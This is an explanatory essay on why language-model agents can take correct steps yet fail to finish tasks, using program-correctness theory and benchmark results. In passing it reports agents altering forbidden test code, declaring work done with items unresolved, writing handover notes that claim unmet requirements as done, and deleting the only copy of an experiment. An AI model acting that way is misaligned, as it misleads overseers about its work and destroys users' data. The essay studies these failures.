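# Why correct steps do not guarantee completed work in language-model agents

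## What agents do, and what "correct step" and "completed task" mean

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and reading what comes back. People use agents to repair software, compare products, analyse data and write up the results. An agent can get a long series of actions right and still not finish the task. How surprising that is depends largely on what "right" and "finish" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

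### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message for the user.

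That message returns control to the user. It may be a report of finished work or a question. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine. The sentence "I added the file" is therefore separate from the file itself, and nothing in the basic loop compares the two.

A step is one round of the loop. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a step as a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returns. All the steps of one attempt make up a run, which papers also call a trajectory, trace or transcript. The runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues collected average 28 steps on software repairs and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reach 200.

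The harness is the software around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four parts that must all operate during the task: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's view, and controls such as limits and checks. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. These parts matter because a model can act only on what the harness shows it. Every model has a context window, a cap on how much text it can take in at once, and when a conversation nears that cap, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. That version could in principle omit a line of the user's request.

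For the same reason, a score measures the model and harness together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites the early coding harness SWE-agent, which solved 12.5% of the tasks on a software benchmark on the first attempt. The paper infers from this result that a redesigned set of commands and feedback changed what the same class of model could do. That inference still holds, although the score is long out of date.

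A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as the logic that scores an attempt, and the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent's last message reads "Your flight has been booked", the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, runs the project's tests after the agent has stopped, and passes a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Some graders also score the steps, but the main reported score is usually based on the outcome.

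### An invented example

Suppose a bookkeeper gives an agent 40 supplier invoices, a bank statement and access to the firm's ledger. The agent must reconcile the invoices with the statement, mark the paid ones in the ledger, and deliver a one-page memo on what needs the owner's attention and a spreadsheet with one row per invoice. The bookkeeper adds, in one line of the request, that the spreadsheet should flag every invoice the firm paid more than 30 days after the invoice date.

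In one run, the agent reads all 40 invoices correctly, matches 38 to payments, finds two unpaid and updates the ledger. The spreadsheet's totals agree with the statement to the cent. The agent then reports that the reconciliation is complete, but it has not written the required memo. In another run, the agent produces both files and gets every figure right, but it doesn't flag late payments in the spreadsheet, even though it read the instruction to do so at the start.

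A reviewer who checked either run line by line would find no misread invoice and no wrong sum. Whether the decision to stop was a wrong step depends on what "correct step" means.

### Three senses of a correct step

In the narrowest sense, a step is correct if its inference is valid. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade model reasoning, counts a step as valid if it contains no error, meaning that the arithmetic is right or the conclusion follows from earlier steps (some researchers require only that it not contradict them). The survey separates validity from groundedness, which is whether the step is true to the information given, and from utility, which is whether the step helps to reach the right answer. A valid step may not be useful, as when an agent correctly adds up the wrong column. Invalid reasoning can also accompany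 a correct answer, and the survey reports that the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. This definition hardly applies to the missing memo, because stopping is hardly an inference.

On a second reading, a step is correct if the evidence available at the time justified the decision to take it. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* describes how Derek Parfit made the same distinction in moral philosophy by separating several senses of "wrong": wrong given all the relevant facts, wrong given what the person believed, and wrong given what the available evidence gave the person decisive reason to believe. The last sense, which is evidence-relative, is the useful one for reviewing an agent's run, because the reviewer generally has information about how the run ended that the agent lacked when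 it acted.

Knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's judgement of it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of the 1988 experiments with 692 online participants, up from the original 20, and found the effect again.

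The third reading looks forward: a step is correct if it leaves the task solvable. Research on automated planning makes this exact. In the formalism that *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) uses, a state *s* is a set of facts. An action *a* is available when its preconditions are among those facts, and taking it removes some facts and adds others, so that the new state is

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*).

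The task is unsolvable from a state if no sequence of available actions leads from there to a state containing every goal fact. A step passes this test if the goal was reachable from *s* and is still reachable from γ(*s*, *a*). Real runs also have a limit on time or steps, which makes the test stricter.

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a puzzle game in which the player unscrews boards. A screw that comes out without freeing a board takes up one of a few free holes. The level is lost when the holes run out, and the game gives no warning. On one hard level, an agent and a known solution both removed four boards in three moves and had two holes left. The solution's next move freed three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent filled the remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of 24 boards still attached, and it followed the same path in 10 of 12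 retries. Every move was legal, but it is less clear that the moves that lost the level were justified, since the whole board was visible and a player who looked far enough ahead could have known where they led.

The invoice task shows more clearly that a step can rest on a valid inference and still make the task impossible to complete. Suppose the agent wants to annotate the bank statement, and according to the editing tool's help page, saving keeps the earlier version. The agent saves, but the help page is out of date, and the save erases half the entries. No other copy exists, so nobody can now complete the reconciliation, even though the agent's inference was valid and the evidence supported it. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the agent marks an invoice as paid because one payment has the same amount and supplier, without opening another invoice that matches equally well. The inference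 is invalid because the payment could have been for either invoice, but the ledger entry is easy to correct and the task remains solvable.

How much the third sense adds depends on what the agent can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which the harness can always roll back by cutting the context, from its changes to the outside world, which can be only partly rolled back. Some of these changes can't be reversed exactly but can be repaired acceptably, such as by apologizing for a mistaken payment reminder. Others, like the overwritten statement, can't be repaired at all.

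Confusing these senses measurably worsens results, at least in mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each step of a solution. One automated way to label their training data is to have a model finish the solution eight times from a given step and call the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This measures whether the model can succeed from that step onward, and a capable model can reach the right answer even from a wrong step. A scorer trained on 860,000 examples labelled this way got 40.1 out of 100 on a test of finding the first error in flawed solutions and recognising sound ones. When another model judged each step in the same data instead, the score rose to 46.5. Human labels gave the highest score, 56.5, from about 264,000 examples, though these covered different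 material.

Studies of agents tend to blend the senses. Rahman and colleagues, who write that "correctness is local", count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions: it is a decision the agent commits to rather than a passive look at the environment, it is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. A justified step that ruins the task therefore counts as correct, and so does a careless step that does no damage. The diversion need not be permanent, since they allow that a later step may offset an error and the run still succeed.

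Stopping without writing the memo was wrong on the evidence if the request was still in the model's context. If the harness had condensed the history and dropped the line about the memo, stopping was reasonable given what was in the context. Whether it was also reasonable given the *available* evidence depends on whether the agent could have reopened the original request. The missing flags are even harder to attribute to a particular step. One annotator might blame the step that wrote the spreadsheet, another might blame the closing message, and a third might find no incorrect step.

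### Three senses of success

"Completed" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the system has reached the right state, that the agent has delivered the required output, or that the person who asked can use that output. In the invoice task, it could mean that the ledger is correct, that the agent has delivered the two files, or that the owner can tell from the memo which suppliers to call.

State is the easiest of these for a program to check, provided the program inspects the environment rather than asking the model whether it succeeded. But checking only state can make a cautious agent look incompetent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent named Fara that was given the task of booking lodging. Fara searched the listings, found the right property at $485 a night and reached the "Confirm and pay" page. It stopped there because its developers had trained it to stop when continuing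 would require personal and payment details. The standard scoring marked the run as a fail. The paper proposes a separate "Safe Pass" for such runs, which seems right as a description of the agent's conduct, although the room was not booked.

Delivery concerns the deliverable, which is the file, answer or changed system the user asked for. It has to exist in the required form, and the request has to state that form. Anthropic describes a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests require a particular location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

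Usability is the most demanding sense of "completed task" and the hardest to score. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to capture it as "satisfactory completion", which means that the work meets the stated requirements, serves its intended purpose, and supports any important claim that needs outside evidence. They set the criteria for each task before the agent starts but allow different answers, and they judge observable properties of the work rather than the user's mood. A travel plan that leaves out essential logistics can look finished but fail this test.

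A run can succeed in one sense and fail in another. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the correct final state by breaking mandatory rules. It notes that a grader looking only at the task will also miss an agent that leaves the database correct but the user misinformed. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. They call every step locally reasonable, but the agent could have inspected the directory before deleting it. A test can also fail an agent that serves the user well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the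 user a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

### Steps against outcomes

Runs fall into four groups, depending on whether their steps are sound and whether the task is completed. A step is sound if the evidence available at the time justified it, and a task is completed if the final result meets every requirement the grader applies.

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
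| **Every step sound** | All figures are right, both files exist and the late payments carry flags | All figures are right, but the harness had dropped the line about the memo and there is no memo |
| **At least one unsound step** | The agent misreads an invoice, the totals disagree, and a later step corrects the entry | The agent misreads an invoice and the error goes into the ledger, the spreadsheet and the memo |

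Where the two runs in the invoice example belong in this table depends on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who checks only readings and sums puts both in the upper right. A reviewer who also treats stopping as a decision, and finds that the whole request was still in the model's context, puts both in the lower right.

Completed runs that contain an unsound step also need attention, because success can hide a fault that affects later runs. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues for scoring the reasoning and the answer separately because, in an agent that uses tools, one wrong intermediate step can do harm downstream even when the final answer is correct.

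Rahman and colleagues sort real runs in much the same way, by whether the task was solved and whether annotators could locate a first mistake. Their failed runs without a locatable first mistake include what they call diffuse failures, in which several weak decisions add up but none is decisive. So finding no wrong step in a failed run does not establish that every step was sound. Several steps may have been slightly poor, each by too little for an annotator to mark.

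## When correct steps add up to a correct result

Long before language models existed, computer scientists worked out why correct steps can still produce a wrong result or no result. The same problem occurs in ordinary programs, where each instruction can do what it should even though the program as a whole does not.

### Partial and total correctness

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out rules for proving what a program does. In the notation now in use, {*P*} *S* {*Q*} means that if condition *P* holds when program *S* starts, and *S* finishes, then *Q* holds at the end. Two such statements combine when the first ends where the second begins:

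from {*P*} *S*₁ {*R*} and {*R*} *S*₂ {*Q*}, infer {*P*} *S*₁; *S*₂ {*Q*}.

People who check an agent step by step hope that something like this rule applies. It helps them only if the middle condition *R* includes everything the second program needs.

The words "and *S* finishes" also leave a loophole. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call a program partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates, and totally correct if it also terminates. A program that runs forever is partially correct for any *Q*, because it never reaches an end at which *Q* is false.

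Agents work in a loop, so the rule for loops matters most here. If a condition *I* survives every pass while the loop's test *B* is true, then *I* still holds when the loop ends, and *B* is false:

from {*I* and *B*} *S* {*I*}, infer {*I*} while *B* do *S* {*I* and not *B*}.

In the invoice task, let *I* be "every row written so far is right". An ordinary program would loop while some invoice has no row yet, so when it ends, every row is right and every invoice has a row. The basic agent loop that Bolin describes continues while the model's reply contains a tool call. When it ends, every row written is right, but some invoices may still have no row.

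### Safety and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport drew a more general distinction between safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens, and liveness properties, which state that some good thing eventually happens. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. No unfinished run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen. *Defining Liveness*, a 1985 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, formally defines *P* as a liveness property if every finite run α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies *P*. Termination is a standard example of a liveness property.

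"No step contains an error" is a safety property, because the first bad step violates it. The software newsletter Computer Things notes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. If the agent just replies that the reconciliation is complete, without reading any invoices, a search for misread invoices will find none.

A reviewer can't point to a step at which a run violated the requirement that the agent eventually deliver both files, because an agent that hasn't written the memo could still write it later.

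One complication in real runs is the limit on steps. According to the encyclopedia site WordDisk, a promise that something will happen within a fixed number of steps is technically a safety property. For example, "Both files exist within 200 steps" can fail at a definite point, step 200, but checking the first 199 steps for errors would not reveal the failure.

The other complication is irreversible damage, such as the overwritten bank statement. After such damage, the agent can no longer complete the task, so completion is not purely a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Here the safety part includes "never destroy the only copy" and "never stop while something is missing", and the liveness part is "eventually stop". A reviewer who checks the closing message against the whole request therefore tests much more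 of what completion requires than one who looks for wrong sums.

### Five conditions, and how each can fail

Applying Hoare's first rule repeatedly shows when correct steps produce a correct result. Suppose step *i* needs precondition preᵢ and establishes postcondition postᵢ. The result is correct if the starting state satisfies pre₁, if the postconditions of steps 1 to *i* that still hold imply preᵢ₊₁, and if the run reaches a last step after which the postconditions that still hold together imply the goal.

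For an agent, this gives five conditions. The request must state the whole goal. Each step's check must cover what later steps rely on. Together, the steps must produce everything the goal requires, and the run must continue until they have. Someone or something must then check the final object. This last condition is needed only because earlier checks may have been done on a copy, a summary or a tool's success message instead of the real files.

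The bookkeeper's request could fail to meet the first condition. The bookkeeper asked for a flag on every invoice that the firm *paid* more than 30 days after the invoice date. If the two unpaid invoices are 90 days old, the bookkeeper presumably wants those flagged too. An agent that follows the request literally leaves them unflagged and still passes every check against the request.

A step can pass its own check and still leave out information that a later step needs. Suppose one supplier writes 03/04/2026 for 3 April and another writes it for 4 March. The agent copies both dates exactly, so both copies pass a check against the page. But the later step that counts the days also needs to know which number is the month. Without that, it can subtract correctly and still get the wrong number of days, which can produce a wrong flag.

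The run without a memo breaks the third condition because none of its steps produces one. Parts that do exist can also fail to fit together. A run would break the fourth condition if the agent kept searching the statement for the two payments it doesn't contain. Each search would correctly find nothing, but the run would reach its limit before the agent wrote the spreadsheet.

The fifth condition fails if the agent checks its own table, finds every entry correct and exports it, but the spreadsheet program then changes invoice number 00417 to 417. The agent missed the error because it never checked the file that the bookkeeper opens.

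### Proofs that a computer checks

In formal mathematics, checking every step is nearly enough to ensure a correct result. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every inference.

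On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

The certification covers most of the conditions above. The goal was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted its wording. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only that statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an export of the whole finished proof, which dozens of people had reproduced. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 modules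 compiled and that the headline theorems relied on only three standard axioms. The axiom check guards against omissions because Lean lets an author fill a gap with a placeholder, but the placeholder then appears in the list of axioms.

Lean checks the steps of the proof, not the steps the AI took to find it, so the certification would be the same however many dead ends the AI followed. Lean can certify a proof only after someone has found it, so it doesn't guarantee that a search for one will ever end.

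The checkers could also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

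People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles as a statement but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement, so a provable statement that doesn't mean what was intended is more dangerous.

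Some statements are very hard to read. Another AI-assisted project proved the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

A valid proof can also prove a different statement from the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

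### A million moves without an error

Language models can also execute very long chains of steps correctly if the task has the right structure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for the 20 disks they used. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) stresses that every move had to be correct.

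The researchers supplied the plan by putting the same rule in every prompt: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. In each call, the model, gpt-4.1-mini, received this rule, the previous move and the current position. It returned one move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call.

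For each move, the program collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, with *k* = 3. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, greater than one half, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and the chance that all *s* moves are right is this quantity raised to the power *s*. The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 when its answers were short, which would almost certainly ruin a run of a million single calls. At exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run with *k* = 2 and about 99.9% with *k* = 3. The actual run finished with no errors.

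The calculation assumes that errors are independent. This was roughly true, since the model got no move wrong in both of two trials on the same 10,000 random moves. But some moves were unusually hard for it. When the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

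Voting also selects the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. It worked here because the right move was the model's most likely answer at every step. If a wrong move had been the most likely answer at some step, taking more votes would have made that error more likely.

Correct moves add up to a solution here because the model is given the plan. The final position fully defines the goal, and each call needs only the current position and the last move. The rule is known to solve the puzzle for any even number of disks, so following it leaves out no necessary move. The program also counts the moves, so the model never has to decide whether it is finished. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of "execution" from the "insight" needed to find a plan, and they leave open whether some important tasks cannot be broken up this way. In a preliminary experiment, agents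 chose how to break up multiplication problems and solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

Voting could probably make reading the dates and amounts on the invoices very reliable, but it would not produce a memo if the plan had no step for writing one.

### Attempts to carry the guarantees over to agents

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Hoare's approach to agent workflows, which are written plans for an agent's steps and their order. A language model annotates each step with preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks whether earlier steps establish what each later step needs. In one workflow that failed, the step meant to verify a software repair needed evidence from the repair step, but the workflow gave it no access to that step's history.

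Many of the defects concerned the workflow as a whole, such as which information reaches which step. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about AI papers, 21 failed the check, but only 8 failed when the researchers removed the conditions that apply to the whole workflow.

To test whether passing the check affects results, Wang and colleagues picked three passing and three failing workflows at random for each of two benchmarks and ran them with five models. On 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.27% on average and the failing ones 43.47%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. The paper's headline improvement of 11.94% is the mean of the two differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the passing workflows solved about a third more. With only three workflows in each group, some of the gap could come from other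 differences, but it appeared for every model on both benchmarks.

The passing workflows still left more than 40% of the software problems unsolved. The proof assumes *LLMExec*, which states that if a step's preconditions hold, the model *can* produce a result that meets the step's postconditions. Lean does not prove this assumption, and even if it is true, the model may still fail to produce such a result. In one run of a workflow that had passed, GPT-5.2 treated a repair as verified while tests were still failing. The framework can be used to check for such violations afterwards, partly by having another model judge the run. The annotations can also be wrong, although a manual review found errors in only 36 of 1,460, and correcting them changed no verdict.

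*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) instead starts from finished runs and proposes a logic with two levels. The outer level describes events over time, with operators for "always" and "eventually", and can express rules such as "never restore a phone line after a record shows that its contract has ended". The inner level covers the reasons for an action. An action is *grounded* if the agent's recorded context contains an argument for it, and that argument and everything it depends on still stand. In one run, an agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold a top-up. The sale broke none of the audited rules about top-ups, but it was ungrounded.

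Huang tested this on 456 customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of them. Adding a check of 19 rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, adding a simplified groundedness check raised it to 401, and adding a statistical monitor raised it to 407. The rule check flagged 30 runs in which the agent restored a line even though the contract had ended, and the benchmark had scored 22 of those as successes. Conversely, one agent worked for 49 steps without breaking an audited rule or making an unsupported claim, but never fixed the customer's fault.

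The paper also shows the difference between safety and liveness in practice. A gate, a program that can refuse an agent's tool calls before they run, can enforce the rule about ended contracts. When Huang replayed the recorded calls through a gate, it rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. But no gate can enforce "run a diagnostic after every repair", because refusing calls can't make the agent run a diagnostic. The agents broke that rule in 23 of the 435 runs where it applied.

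Even the guarantee about restorations holds only if every relevant call goes through the gate, and it covers only what the records show about a contract. Those records may be out of date. The replay doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal, so it can't show that more customers would get a working phone. The check for groundedness depends on accurately reconstructing the agent's reasons from its text, and the rules are one interpretation of one company's policy. Huang does not count the 49 unflagged runs as compliant, since they may have broken a requirement that nobody had written down.

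## The gap between partial scores and completed tasks

A benchmark can score the same run in two ways. A partial score gives credit for the share of tests or requirements the agent's work meets, while a strict pass rate counts only tasks where the work meets all of them. When a benchmark publishes both, the difference shows how often agents get much of a task right without finishing it. As of late 2026, the difference is often large, though it varies a lot between kinds of work.

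TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in a simulated software firm, was an early attempt to give agents credit for progress. Its designers divided each task into checkpoints worth a number of points and used the formula

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0).

An agent that earned 60% of the points without finishing therefore scored 30%. Several newer benchmarks report progress and completion separately, which makes the gap easier to see.

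### A simulated software company

One of the widest gaps appears in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 development assignments, each in a different real software project. The projects cover 11 programming languages. The agent joins a simulated firm with 26 colleagues, all played by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and limited knowledge.

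*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a handover text of a little over 200 words. The agent can also consult a project board, documents, chat histories and old code changes, but it has to ask colleagues, six on average, for much of what it needs to know. It has eight hours to collect the requirements, write and test the code, and leave a note on what it has done. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average.

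Some of the firm's records are misleading. Antipov (2026) reports in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* that documents may describe solutions the firm rejected long ago, or contradict what developers wrote in their chats. A colleague may know only part of the answer, refer the agent to someone else or put off replying.

The researchers then run tests the agent has not seen. The partial score is the share of "fail-to-pass" tests that pass. These tests fail on the original code and should pass once the new feature works. To complete a task, the agent must meet every requirement and break nothing that worked before.

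GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of the 101 assignments (7.92%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more tests, 63.8%, but completed 7 assignments (6.93%). The next best of the 11 models, Seed Evolving, passed 39.1% and completed one. None of the others completed more than one. In a typical run, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages, and it obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

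Failing to find out what the firm wants cannot be the only reason the agents leave assignments unfinished. When GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving were given all the requirements at the start, the share of tests each passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither completed any more assignments. They had completed so few to begin with that an improvement of two or three would be hard to tell from chance.

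A closer analysis of Claude Opus 5.5's runs found losses at each stage. On average, 93% of the agent's first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question, even though, according to Antipov, it still had hours left.

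The agent often failed even when it knew the requirement. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the assigned work. It declared one project finished even though its own notes listed eight unresolved items. In 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests, it altered or deleted test code.

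The handover notes were unreliable too. Of the 826 requirements Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests, so anyone using the notes to decide what still needed work would have missed them.

This breakdown covers only one model and relies on GPT-6 Astra to classify what the agent did. Cornelißen notes that the links between behaviour and results are exploratory. Real colleagues might also be more or less forthcoming than simulated ones. None of this affects the counts of passed tests and completed assignments, which come from running the code.

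### The arithmetic of strict scoring

A strict pass rate can be low even when most checks pass. Suppose a task has *n* checks and the agent's work passes each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all of them is *p*ⁿ. With five checks at 63% each, this is

0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10,

so the agent completes about one task in ten. With 20 such checks it would complete about one in 10,000. To complete half of its tasks, an agent would need to pass 87% of the checks when each task has five, and 97% when each has 20.

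Real tests are not independent, because tests of the same feature tend to pass or fail together and some assignments are easier than others. If an agent passed either all or none of the tests on each assignment, an average score of 63% would mean it completed 63% of the assignments. If it failed at least one test on every assignment, it could have the same average and complete none. The average partial score therefore sets an upper limit on the completion rate but no lower limit above zero.

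In the experiment with full requirements, GPT-6 Astra's completions did not rise at all. If assignments behaved like five independent checks, an increase from 63% to 79% per check would have raised completion from 10% to 31%. The additional passes must therefore have been almost entirely in assignments where something else still failed. A plausible explanation is that a few assignments are easy enough to finish either way, while most have so many requirements, or such hard ones, that meeting some of them still leaves others unmet.

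### The same gap on other benchmarks

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests coding agents on programs whose requirements keep growing. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes a first version of a program, then extends its own code at each later checkpoint. It gets a description with examples but no test suite, so it must work out unusual cases itself.

The benchmark has three solve rates. The *core* rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes the core tests. The *isolated* rate counts only checkpoints at which it passes all the tests for that checkpoint. The *strict* rate counts only those for which the agent has also solved every earlier checkpoint of the same problem. At its extra-high effort setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 136 of the 196 checkpoints (69.4%) by the core measure, 62 (31.6%) by the isolated measure and 32 (16.3%) by the strict measure.

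Much of the drop therefore comes from requirements outside the core, before earlier checkpoints count toward the score. The top agent also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort has the highest core rate (74.0%), GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest isolated rate, and GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers professional work more broadly, with 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. In one task, the agent turns a company's annual report into structured financial data, and in another it lays out a circuit board. Programs compare the results with hidden reference answers. The benchmark reports both the share of tasks fully completed (the pass rate) and an average score that includes partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks, with an average score of 77.4%. If a completed task earns full credit, its incomplete tasks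 averaged about 58%. Snorkel AI also lists a newer result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed 47.5%.

Agents earn similar partial scores on two other benchmarks but complete a smaller share of the tasks. *ClawMark* (Meng et al., 2026) tests agents as office co-workers on tasks that run over several simulated days while the environment changes. Stripe Evals, from the payments company, tests whether coding agents can build working payment integrations. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Stripe Evals results alongside those of SWE-CoWork.

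| Benchmark | Agent | Partial score | Completed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% of new tests | 6.9% of assignments | Cornelißen |
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% of new tests | 7.9% of assignments | Cornelißen |
| SlopCodeBench | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 69.4% of checkpoints (core) | 16.3% of checkpoints (strict) | Snorkel AI |
| ClawMark | Best result on each measure | 75.8 (weighted score) | 20.0% of tasks | *ClawMark* |
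| Stripe Evals | All runs | 78.1% (average score) | 29.4% of runs | Faisal |
| Agents' Last Exam | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% (average score) | 45.9% of tasks | Snorkel AI |

The partial scores vary less than the completion rates. In the last three rows, partial scores are within three points of each other, while completion ranges from 20% to 46%. The benchmarks weight their checks differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But a reader can't tell from a score of 77% alone whether an agent finishes one task in five or nearly one in two.

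ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, has 100 everyday tasks in which the agent receives a short request and a realistic workspace of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 13 models, at 62.5%, and that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at about a sixth of the cost. These scores are averages over attempts, and the share of tasks that succeed on every attempt is lower.

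In 51% of the failures on ShellBench, the agent left out information. In 87% of those cases, or about 44% of all failures, it had already collected the information it left out. These runs resemble the invoice run with the missing flags.

### Whether the gap comes from the scoring

There is some truth in the objection that all-or-nothing scoring creates the gap. With enough requirements, any agent can look incapable, and a program with one mislabelled button would get the same score as one that does nothing. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests but failed at least one other test at 74 SlopCodeBench checkpoints, and some of those programs might serve a user well. For example, one problem asks for a scheduled backup tool. A version that mishandled a rare file pattern could still be useful to someone who never had such a file.

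Hidden tests may also be unfair, like the Terminal-Bench tests that required an unstated file location, and failing one such test means failing the whole assignment. If agents are given the full requirements, their failures can't be blamed on missing requirements, but some tests may still check for more than the requirements state.

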